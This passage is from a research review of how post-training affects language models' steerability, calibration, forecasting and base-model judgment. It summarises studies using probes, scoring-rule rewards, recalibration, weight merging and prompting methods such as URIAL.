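When a model fails to give the opposing view on request, it may be unable to tell which answer expresses that view, or it may recognize the answer and not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that recognition usually fell at about the same rate as steerability, and that recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed. They conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss of steerability.

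However, the recognition test has the same weakness as the multiple-choice steering test. A model that has learned to always pick the trained side from two such options will fail to "recognize" the other side even if it can tell them apart. The free-form answers suggest that the models could still tell them apart, at least partly, because writing in favor of a view requires some idea of what the view is.

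In a follow-up with American survey questions, the researchers trained models toward the majority answers of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so worse recognition can't explain this drop in steerability.

To test the link directly, the researchers trained the one-sided Llama models to match answers to descriptions of both sides. As the table shows, the models regained both recognition and steerability, while their default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it. Free-form steerability rose to 6.63, slightly above where it started. The recovery took only a small number of updates, which suggests that one-sided training had suppressed the ability more than erased it.

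The repair was imperfect. In one run the default fell to 35%, and in another only 21% of the free-form answers were valid. The recognition questions were also worded like the steering prompts, so the models may have learned a closely related task instead of recovering a general ability.

Dierking and colleagues say their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. Every example in these runs pushed the model in the same direction, whereas a real assistant also sees many examples of following users' instructions, which may protect its steerability. The researchers also ran each setting only once, so the experiment can't show how much the results vary by chance. However, they cite earlier work by Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models on a broad set of tasks.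 An effect in the same direction is therefore plausible in real assistants, but these experiments probably exaggerate its size.

The same paper proposes changing the RLHF objective for questions on which people reasonably disagree. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, q, and subtracts a second penalty, (1/η) · KL(p ‖ q), where p is the mix the model expresses. A smaller η makes the penalty stronger. In the earlier example, RLHF with β = 4 raised a view from 60% to 92% of answers. If the developer sets q to the original 60–40 mix and η to 4, the view rises only to about 80%. With these values of q and η, it stays at or below 92% however large β becomes.

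In two preliminary tests, a practical version of this method moved the model's answers on one dimension closer to the chosen mix while a reward pushed its answers on another dimension to one side. The researchers have yet to show that it preserves steerability.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

One-sided training rewards the same answer whatever the facts are. In forecasting, developers can instead reward a model for accuracy, because they can score its probabilities once the outcomes are known.

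In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The prompts included news headlines published before the forecast date. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. The researchers later added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

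In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Their reward was the log score, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the probability the model gave the event. They tested the model on more generated questions and on human-written ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. In both studies, the test forecasts came from later dates than the training forecasts.

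| Test questions | Reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Log | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| 500 generated from news | Log | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

The improvements are substantial, but the starting scores were poor. Before training, Qwen3-32B did barely better on Metaculus than a forecaster who always says 50%, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, much better than the trained model. The trained model's Polymarket score comes from averaging seven forecasts, which may account for a little of the gain. Averaging doesn't explain the Metaculus result, because the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B still scored 0.239.

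The scores don't show how much of the gain came from learning how often such events happen overall. Learning that would improve the scores without making the model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Most of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose system generated many of the questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The Polymarket experiment also shows that a good reward isn't enough. When the model was trained on the same Brier reward with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many of those were exactly 0% or 100%. GRPO samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division obscures how heavily the Brier reward penalizes a confident mistake.

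Suppose a kind of event happens 90% of the time, and the model samples two forecasts, 90% and 100%. When the event happens, the forecast of 100% scores better by 0.01. When it doesn't, that forecast scores worse by 0.19, so the forecast of 90% is better on average. After the division, however, the size of the difference no longer matters, so training favors the forecast of 100% because it scores better nine times out of ten. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues removed the division, only 8% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish until they added further safeguards.

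### Rewarding honest confidence along with right answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a Brier term to the ordinary RLVR reward for correct answers. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

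A log score would not work here. A model that accurately stated 50% confidence would have an expected score of 0.5 + log 0.5 = −0.19. It could score higher, at 0, by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Forecasting avoids this problem because the model can't choose which event it predicts.

The researchers trained two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, one with a reward for correctness only and the other with the Brier term added. Both trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs. The table shows how well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, on HotpotQA and averaged over six other tests. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

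| | Base model | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other tests: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other tests: ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other tests: AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness only, the model's ECE equaled its error rate on HotpotQA and the other tests. It must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time, which made its stated confidence useless. The probabilities of its answer tokens still carried some information about its errors, with an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. The copy trained with the Brier term learned to put such information into words, with almost no loss of accuracy.

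The second copy's prompt also asked it to analyze its uncertainty, but separate tests showed that most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the request from the second copy's prompt raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

An ECE of 0.21 on other tests is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

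Rewarding only correctness doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained copies of three Qwen3 models on the same 500 multiple-choice questions, using either SFT or RLVR. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave its final answer letter. Averaged over the three models, ECE on new questions of the same kind was 0.226 before training, 0.187 after RLVR and 0.074 after SFT. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.8% with RLVR but only to 76.3% with SFT.

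RLVR left the models overconfident because it had no better-calibrated answers to select. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each training question, the models gave their final choice a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of the answers. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning toward a different answer. The final choice changed at least 92% of the time, and the models were again almost certain of it. The probability of the last token seems to depend on what the reasoning concluded rather than on how likely that conclusion is to be right.

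However, the RLVR models in their comparison also reasoned before answering, while the SFT models answered directly, and this could explain much of the difference in calibration. A cleaner comparison kept RLVR but added a term that pushed the probabilities behind wrong choices toward an even split. This lowered ECE from 0.187 to 0.131, with an average accuracy of 78.4%.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

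In RLHF, a model can learn overconfidence from the reward model. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one ending with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. ArmoRM, a public reward model, rated the more confident copy higher 97% of the time when the answer was good and 87% of the time when it was bad.

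The researchers then attached a high confidence score to the worse of two different answers and a low score to the better one. ArmoRM preferred the worse answer 59% of the time, up from 8% without the scores. The bias was much weaker in a DPO model used as a reward model, which preferred the more confident copy of an answer about 60% of the time.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other scores the answer without its confidence statement and changes that score r to

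r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average earns an extra 0.8 at 90% confidence and loses 0.8 at 10%. The adjustment is not a proper scoring rule, because the best confidence to state is always 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model expects to score below or above average. It also relies on the reward model's opinion of the answer instead of the truth.

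The researchers tested two models on six datasets with two styles of prompt. Across these 24 cases, ECE averaged 0.378 for the starting SFT models and 0.362 after ordinary RLHF. It fell to 0.307 with the retrained reward model and 0.298 with the adjusted score. Both corrections made the models less overconfident but barely improved how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with average AUROC rising from 0.555 after ordinary RLHF to about 0.56 with either correction.

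Leng and colleagues also write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but it lowered ECE in 13 of their 24 cases. A reward model's bias toward confidence may do little harm if the training prompts rarely ask for a confidence score.

### How much depends on the target

In several of these papers, "base model" means the model the researchers started with, even if it had already been post-trained. The 14-billion-parameter model in the Polymarket study had already learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The "pretrained baseline" in *Future-as-Label* was a version of Qwen3-32B that already reasoned before answering, and Yaldiz and colleagues also started from post-trained Qwen3 models. Leng and colleagues started from SFT models and described them as such. Gains over these starting points show that post-training can improve judgment, but they may come partly from repairing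 damage done by earlier post-training, so they don't show that the final models judge better than the original pretrained ones.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* started from a pretrained model, but it compared confidence stated in words, and base models are bad at stating their confidence this way. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by how often a model gave each answer, and found base models well calibrated. Training may therefore have improved the model's reports of its uncertainty without improving the underlying estimates.

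The same study is the best evidence that the target of training matters. Changing the reward made the model's nearly useless confidence informative while accuracy stayed about the same, so reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably cause overconfidence. The target doesn't determine everything, though, because GRPO produced extreme forecasts even with a reward that favored honest ones.

The evidence for improvement also comes only from questions that events or an answer key can settle, and from models of at most 32 billion parameters. Dierking and colleagues did train on questions without a right answer, but they chose in advance which side the model should favor. None of these experiments rewarded a model for weighing a moral or strategic argument well. To do that, a developer would first need a way to score how well the model weighs the argument.

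## Whether lost judgment is still inside the post-trained model

A little further training restored steerability in Dierking and colleagues' one-sided models, but it may have retaught the ability instead of recovering it. Researchers can look for suppressed judgment more directly by examining a model's internal states as it answers. If those states contain information that the answers don't reflect, the model has kept it without using it.

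### Comparing internal states with answers

Laubrock made this comparison in six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. In the first task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. A model's score for a text was the log-probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. Base and post-trained models received the same plain-text prompt.

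Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well these scores separate the two kinds of text. Suppose a model's scores average 2 for AI texts and 1 for human texts, and each set follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1, and a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text 76% of the time. If a new prompt lowered every score by 5, the model would call almost every text human, but d′ would still be 1 because the distances between the scores would be the same. A d′ of 0 means the scores separate the texts no better than chance, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to get higher AI scores than AI texts do.

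To find out what the models represented, Laubrock trained linear probes to predict the author from the internal state at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. He tested the probes on texts from sources they had not seen.

| d′ | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
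| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probe column gives the median over base and post-trained models, and the other columns give averages over the six models. The probes separated the texts far better than the answers did. The average loss from post-training, 0.34, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. A fall from 0.34 to 0 would lower the share of mixed pairs a model orders correctly from about 60% to 50%, so the loss is modest, and the base models were already poor judges.

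The effect also varied by model and prompt. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, while OLMo 2's rose from −0.07 to 0.28 on the chat messages. Over three wordings of the prompt, d′ fell by an average of 0.29, but it fell under all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Many models also gave the same answer to nearly every text, so the loss was often in how strongly they preferred that answer, which a user would not have seen.

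### What the probes can show

The probes identified authorship better than the models' answers did. The models had therefore kept clues to who wrote a text, but this doesn't show that they ever had a sound judgment of authorship to suppress. A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, so the clues are in the text itself and a model that processes the text will almost certainly represent them. The probe also learns from labels which clues go with AI writing. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, with a d′ of about −0.5, because the features that mark AI writing in one kind of text can mark human writing in another.

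The models may also have lost some information. After post-training, probes at the answer position did worse on at least one set of texts in four of the six model families. The largest fall was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries.

Examples in the prompt recovered part of the ability without any training. When Laubrock put 16 labeled texts before the question, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. But in all five comparisons between a post-trained model and its base, the post-trained model still did worse with the examples. So the examples corrected mistakes that both models made but did not remove the loss from post-training.

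Post-training also changed how the models used evidence in the prompt. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, which should raise the log-odds of answering "AI" by log 16, or 2.77. The base models gave this information too little weight, and their log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models, the log-odds rose too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. This is partly because the post-trained models' log-odds were more extreme in general. The size of the rise also depended on the wording. Gemma 3 4B's log-odds rose by 10.65 when the sentence gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first.

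Other researchers can't check the authorship results on the same texts. The newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and Laubrock has not yet asked the students who wrote the chat messages for consent to publish them.

### Negated statements

So that others could repeat the test, Laubrock used a public set of 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Each pair contained one true and one false statement. Probes could tell them apart almost perfectly in every model, with a d′ of at least 4.31 out of a maximum of 4.54. The table gives the d′ of the models' answers.

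| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four base models answered badly, and all four answered well after post-training. The elicitation view predicts this, since the base models had the information but did not reliably use it in their answers. The two Gemma base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on the words "True" and "False", so their scores are less certain. Post-training could not improve base models that already answered perfectly, and Olmo 3 got slightly worse.

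A further test suggests what went wrong in OLMo 2 and Apertus. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested it on negated ones. In both base models, the probe got the negated statements backwards, which suggests that it was detecting whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe classified negated statements correctly.

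Post-training made little difference to performance on a third task, judging plain statements about varied facts. In OLMo 2, the base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79, already close to the probe's 2.15. Post-training seems to help most when a model represents information that its answers don't reflect, and less when the model's knowledge is the limit.

### Where post-training made the difference

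Laubrock used two methods to locate these changes inside the network. Both rely on a base model and its post-trained version having the same structure and the same starting weights.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. If post-training changed only the last step, in which the model turns its internal result into a word, the upper layers should determine how well the combined model judges. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, swapping the first 8 was instead enough to restore or destroy the ability. On the textbook summaries, d′ was 0.43 for the base model and −0.04 after SFT. The first 8 base layers under 24 SFT layers gave 0.59, while the first 8 SFT layers under 24 base layers gave −0.50. Both combinations fell outside the range of the two original models, so stitching has effects of its own, and the results show which weights can carry the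 difference but don't establish where the error arises.

Activation patching copies internal states from one version of a model into another at chosen words and a chosen layer. At layer 16 of Apertus, copying the base model's states for the words of the text into the SFT model left d′ near zero. Copying the states for the question and answer cue after the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, the difference came from the information each version had taken from the text to answer the question, not from how it represented the text at that layer.

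The reverse exchange bears more directly on suppression. When the Apertus base model received the SFT model's states for the text at layer 16, its d′ stayed at 0.43. The SFT model's representation of the text therefore seems to have kept the information the base model uses. This is not conclusive, because the base model had already taken some information from its own representation of the text before layer 16. The same exchange at lower layers reduced d′ to between 0.21 and 0.33, so SFT had changed Apertus's representation of the text somewhat.

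The two models differed on negated statements. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's layer 12 states for the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. SFT had changed how the model represented a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. In Apertus, most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. Post-training can therefore change a model's representations as well as how the model uses them.

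### What 2,000 labeled examples did

The training data may explain why post-training harmed models' ability to judge whether an AI had written a text but repaired their ability to judge whether a statement was true. In OLMo 2's SFT data, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Apertus's data showed the same contrast. The search used word patterns and could have missed unusually phrased requests, so Laubrock also ran a training experiment.

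Every run started from the OLMo 2 7B base model and used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs also used about 2,000 judgments of who had written German news articles, labeled either correctly or at random. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
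| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's judgment of news and textbooks, even though a different AI had written the texts in those tests. The same labels made its judgment of chat messages worse than chance. A probe could still separate the chat messages about as well as in the base model (d′ of 1.32 versus 1.42).

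The model had apparently learned to apply the clues from news to everything. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the original base model and used it to score the chat messages. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Scores from classifiers that only counted words or letter sequences matched the answers less well. Training seems to have made the answers follow features that the base model already represented, even where those features were misleading.

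A small amount of training can therefore improve or damage a judgment while leaving the underlying information in place. But the runs without added judgments did not reproduce the losses on newspapers and textbooks that occurred in OLMo 2's official SFT. These runs used only about 2% of the official conversations and a lighter form of training. The experiment shows that training data can have this kind of effect, but not that it caused the original loss.

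### Calibration with a base model as the reference

Several groups have restored calibration without retraining the assistant. If the information used in a correction could have come from elsewhere, such as a base model or a set of labeled answers, the correction does not show that the assistant kept it.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two corrections on post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. The first gives the assistant's answer to the base model and uses the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. The second uses a trained linear map to turn the assistant's final internal states into approximations of the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer to get probabilities. This avoids running the full base model on new questions. Neither correction needs answers labeled right or wrong. The table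 shows TriviaQA results averaged over the three models.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's own probabilities | 0.242 | 0.256 |
| Assistant's probabilities, temperature fitted to labeled answers | 0.047 | 0.183 |
| Base model's probabilities for the assistant's answer | 0.057 | 0.182 |
| Assistant's internal states, through the linear map | 0.070 | 0.191 |

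The result for the base model's probabilities shows that the base model had useful information about which answers were right, but not whether the assistant kept it. An assistant that had lost all of that information would still get the same confidence scores if it wrote the same answers.

The linear map is better evidence because it is the same for every question, so whatever distinguishes one question from another must come from the assistant's own states. It also worked about as well on datasets it wasn't trained on. Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training. On TriviaQA, the map brought OLMo 2's ECE below 0.06 after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, so the information was still recoverable after each stage.

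Low ECE alone would not establish this, since a model can have low ECE without being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The last three methods in the table scored the same answers and had fairly low ECE, so their similar Brier scores mean that they separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On these questions, once a temperature had reduced the assistants' overconfidence, their own probabilities were about as informative as the base models'. This suggests that post-training had mostly exaggerated the assistants' confidence rather than removed the information behind it.

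The recovery was less complete elsewhere. Averaged over all five datasets, ECE was 0.370 for the assistants' own probabilities, 0.186 with the linear map and 0.087 with a temperature fitted to labeled answers. All five datasets consist of questions with known answers, and the study did not test long answers or complex reasoning.

Borrowing a base model's confidence may not work for reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that this method did worse on five Qwen3 models than measuring how often a model's repeated answers agreed. One possible reason is that after reading a long argument for an answer, a base model will also assign that answer a high probability, whether or not the argument is sound.

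### Borrowing only a temperature

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model only to choose a temperature for the assistant. The obvious choice, the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the base model's, makes the assistant underconfident. Post-training usually improves accuracy, so when the two models choose different answers, the base model's probability for the assistant's answer is often too low.

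Suppose a question has four options, and the assistant gives A a high probability and splits the rest equally among the other three. If the base model gives A only 20%, no temperature can bring the assistant's probability for A down that far, because even an infinite temperature leaves every option at 25%. The best-fitting temperature for this question is therefore infinite, and a few questions like it can push the chosen temperature far too high.

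The method, called DACA, therefore uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. With a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, it reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.68% to 8.60% without using labels. Fitting the temperatures to labeled answers reduced it slightly less, to 9.75%.

Temperature scaling raises or lowers an assistant's confidence on all questions together, so the differences in its confidence between questions on one subject still come from its own probabilities. But a lower expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that the assistant is more often right when it is more confident.

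DACA also worked when the reference model came from another company. Luo and colleagues used the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose a temperature for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ECE on a set of medical questions fell from 21.23% to 6.99%. Gemma's outputs can give only a rough estimate of how often a capable model will be right on such questions, but that was enough to correct most of the overconfidence. They can't show what GPT-4o's own base model knew.

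Recalibrating with labeled data raises a similar problem. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained preference-optimized models further on questions with known answers and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 14–20% to 2–7%. The models may have learned this calibration from the new training, so the result doesn't show that they already had it.

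### Merging the weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, combined base and post-trained models by blending their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the merged model is

(1 − λ) × base weight + λ × post-trained weight,

so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the post-trained one. Their main results use a related method that blends along an arc instead of a straight line. Neither requires any training.

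Some merged models were more accurate than both of the models they combined. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5% before post-training and 29.1% after it. The merged model with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, and its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model. These accuracy differences are small and could be due to chance. The gains were larger for the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, where the best merged models scored more than 4 points higher than the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For the 12-billion-parameter model, part of this gain was accuracy lost in post-training and then recovered, since the base model had scored 2.6 points higher than the post-trained one.

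On SimBench, a test of how well models simulate human behavior, merging also improved predictions of how people's answers divide. The best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained model and 7.7 for the base model. The base model's low score is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training simply removes human-like judgment and merging restores it.

Hu and colleagues show that a model can be useful without its calibration getting so much worse. However, merged models with more of the base model's weights followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. Merging also can't show that the post-trained model kept any of the base model's judgment, since the improvement may come entirely from the base model's weights. The same limitation applies to the stitched Apertus model that judged authorship better than either original.

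### Asking for several answers

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights or require a base model, so anything new in the output must come from the post-trained model or the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses prompting to recover variety. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, rather than a single answer, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The user or a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

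Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the lost variety to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. The formula for the RLHF optimum shows why this bias would narrow a model's answers. Suppose it adds α log π₀(y) to the reward for an answer y, where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

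π₀(y)^(1 + k),

where k is α divided by the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A heavier penalty therefore means less narrowing. With k = 4, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 88–12. This kind of narrowing would be fully reversible, because dividing the log-odds by 5 gives 60–40 again.

Asking for a list may avoid the problem because it changes what a typical reply looks like. When a model is asked for one joke, the most typical reply may be the same joke every time, but a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. If this explanation is right, the stated probabilities may not be necessary.

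*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports this explanation. It compares Verbalized Sampling with an ordinary request for many answers to simple questions, and measures coverage, the share of possible answers that a model produces. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for the ordinary request and 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Users who want more variety can therefore just ask for a long list.

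These results show that assistants can produce many answers they would rarely give when asked for only one, so at least some of the variety is still in the model and can be brought out with a different prompt. But listing many answers to a simple question is much easier than finding a neglected consideration in a moral or strategic argument. To test whether assistants can still do the harder task, researchers could ask one for a long list of considerations on a contested question, sample the base model many times on the same question, and have people who know the subject check whether any good points appear only in the base model's answers.

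## Whether base models had usable judgment to begin with

Post-training can only erode good judgment if base models had it to begin with. Their well-calibrated answers to trivia are some evidence that they did, but people who want advice need a model that can consider a question and give a sound answer. Researchers have tested how close base models come to this when given a good prompt, or when someone samples many answers and keeps the best.

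### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the elicitation view its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which formats to use when responding to users. If so, a small amount of post-training should be enough to make a good assistant.

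"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by applying SFT to a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model with only 1,000 examples, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as the answer from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's earlier RLHF model, in 65%. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half as excellent and six as failures.

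This shows that a strong base model needs few examples to write answers people like. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because crowd workers may reward a clear, friendly answer whose reasoning is poor. The assistants also had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate post-training.

Later work found that some abilities need much more training than style does. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples gave models the right style, but their performance on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more examples. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that giving a base model only the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned made its answers safe and non-toxic,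 but left it behind the aligned model on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Making a base model answer like an assistant

If post-training mostly teaches format, a good prompt might replace it. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the text so far and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the remaining tokens were stylistic or cautionary, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

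These figures overstate how often the two models would reach the same conclusion, because the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had already begun. If the chat model opens with "No", the base model may agree with almost every later word even though it would have opened with "Yes" on its own. Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of answers, which is often where the verdict appears.

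They then wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example questions with answers. GPT-4 rated the base models' answers to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the safety of their answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

| | Base model, simple template | Base model, URIAL | Post-trained model |
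|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With this prompt, two of the three base models scored slightly higher than their official assistants. Lin and colleagues also give an example that fits the erosion view. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the Mistral base model correctly answered yes, while the SFT version answered no. But open models, including those using URIAL, remained weak at mathematics and coding, and the researchers still recommend training for such tasks.

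Some of the judgment also came from the prompt. The researchers wrote its example answers in the style of ChatGPT. In one example, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with URIAL. The base model could apply the example to new requests, but the researchers had chosen the standard it followed.

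The match was less close on a different test, MT-Bench, in which models answer a question and then a follow-up, and each answer is scored out of 10. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used it to test URIAL on more base models, including the base version of GPT-4.

| | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B: base with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
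| Llama 2 70B: post-trained | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B: base with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Llama 3 70B: post-trained | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4: base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4: post-trained | 8.96 | 9.03 |

Llama 2 70B, one of the models Lin and colleagues had tested, again scored close to its assistant version. The newer and stronger base models scored well below theirs, especially on follow-ups, partly because URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. Adding some raised the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its assistant version. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped improving scores after 10 to 30 examples.

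Base models were also much more sensitive than post-trained models to how the researchers used them. At temperature 0, where a model always writes its most probable next token, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Its scores depended heavily on the temperature, while the post-trained version did about equally well at every setting. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 with six good examples in its prompt but 2.13 when the researchers paired each answer with the wrong question. This sensitivity fits the elicitation view's claim that post-training makes a model's existing abilities more reliable.

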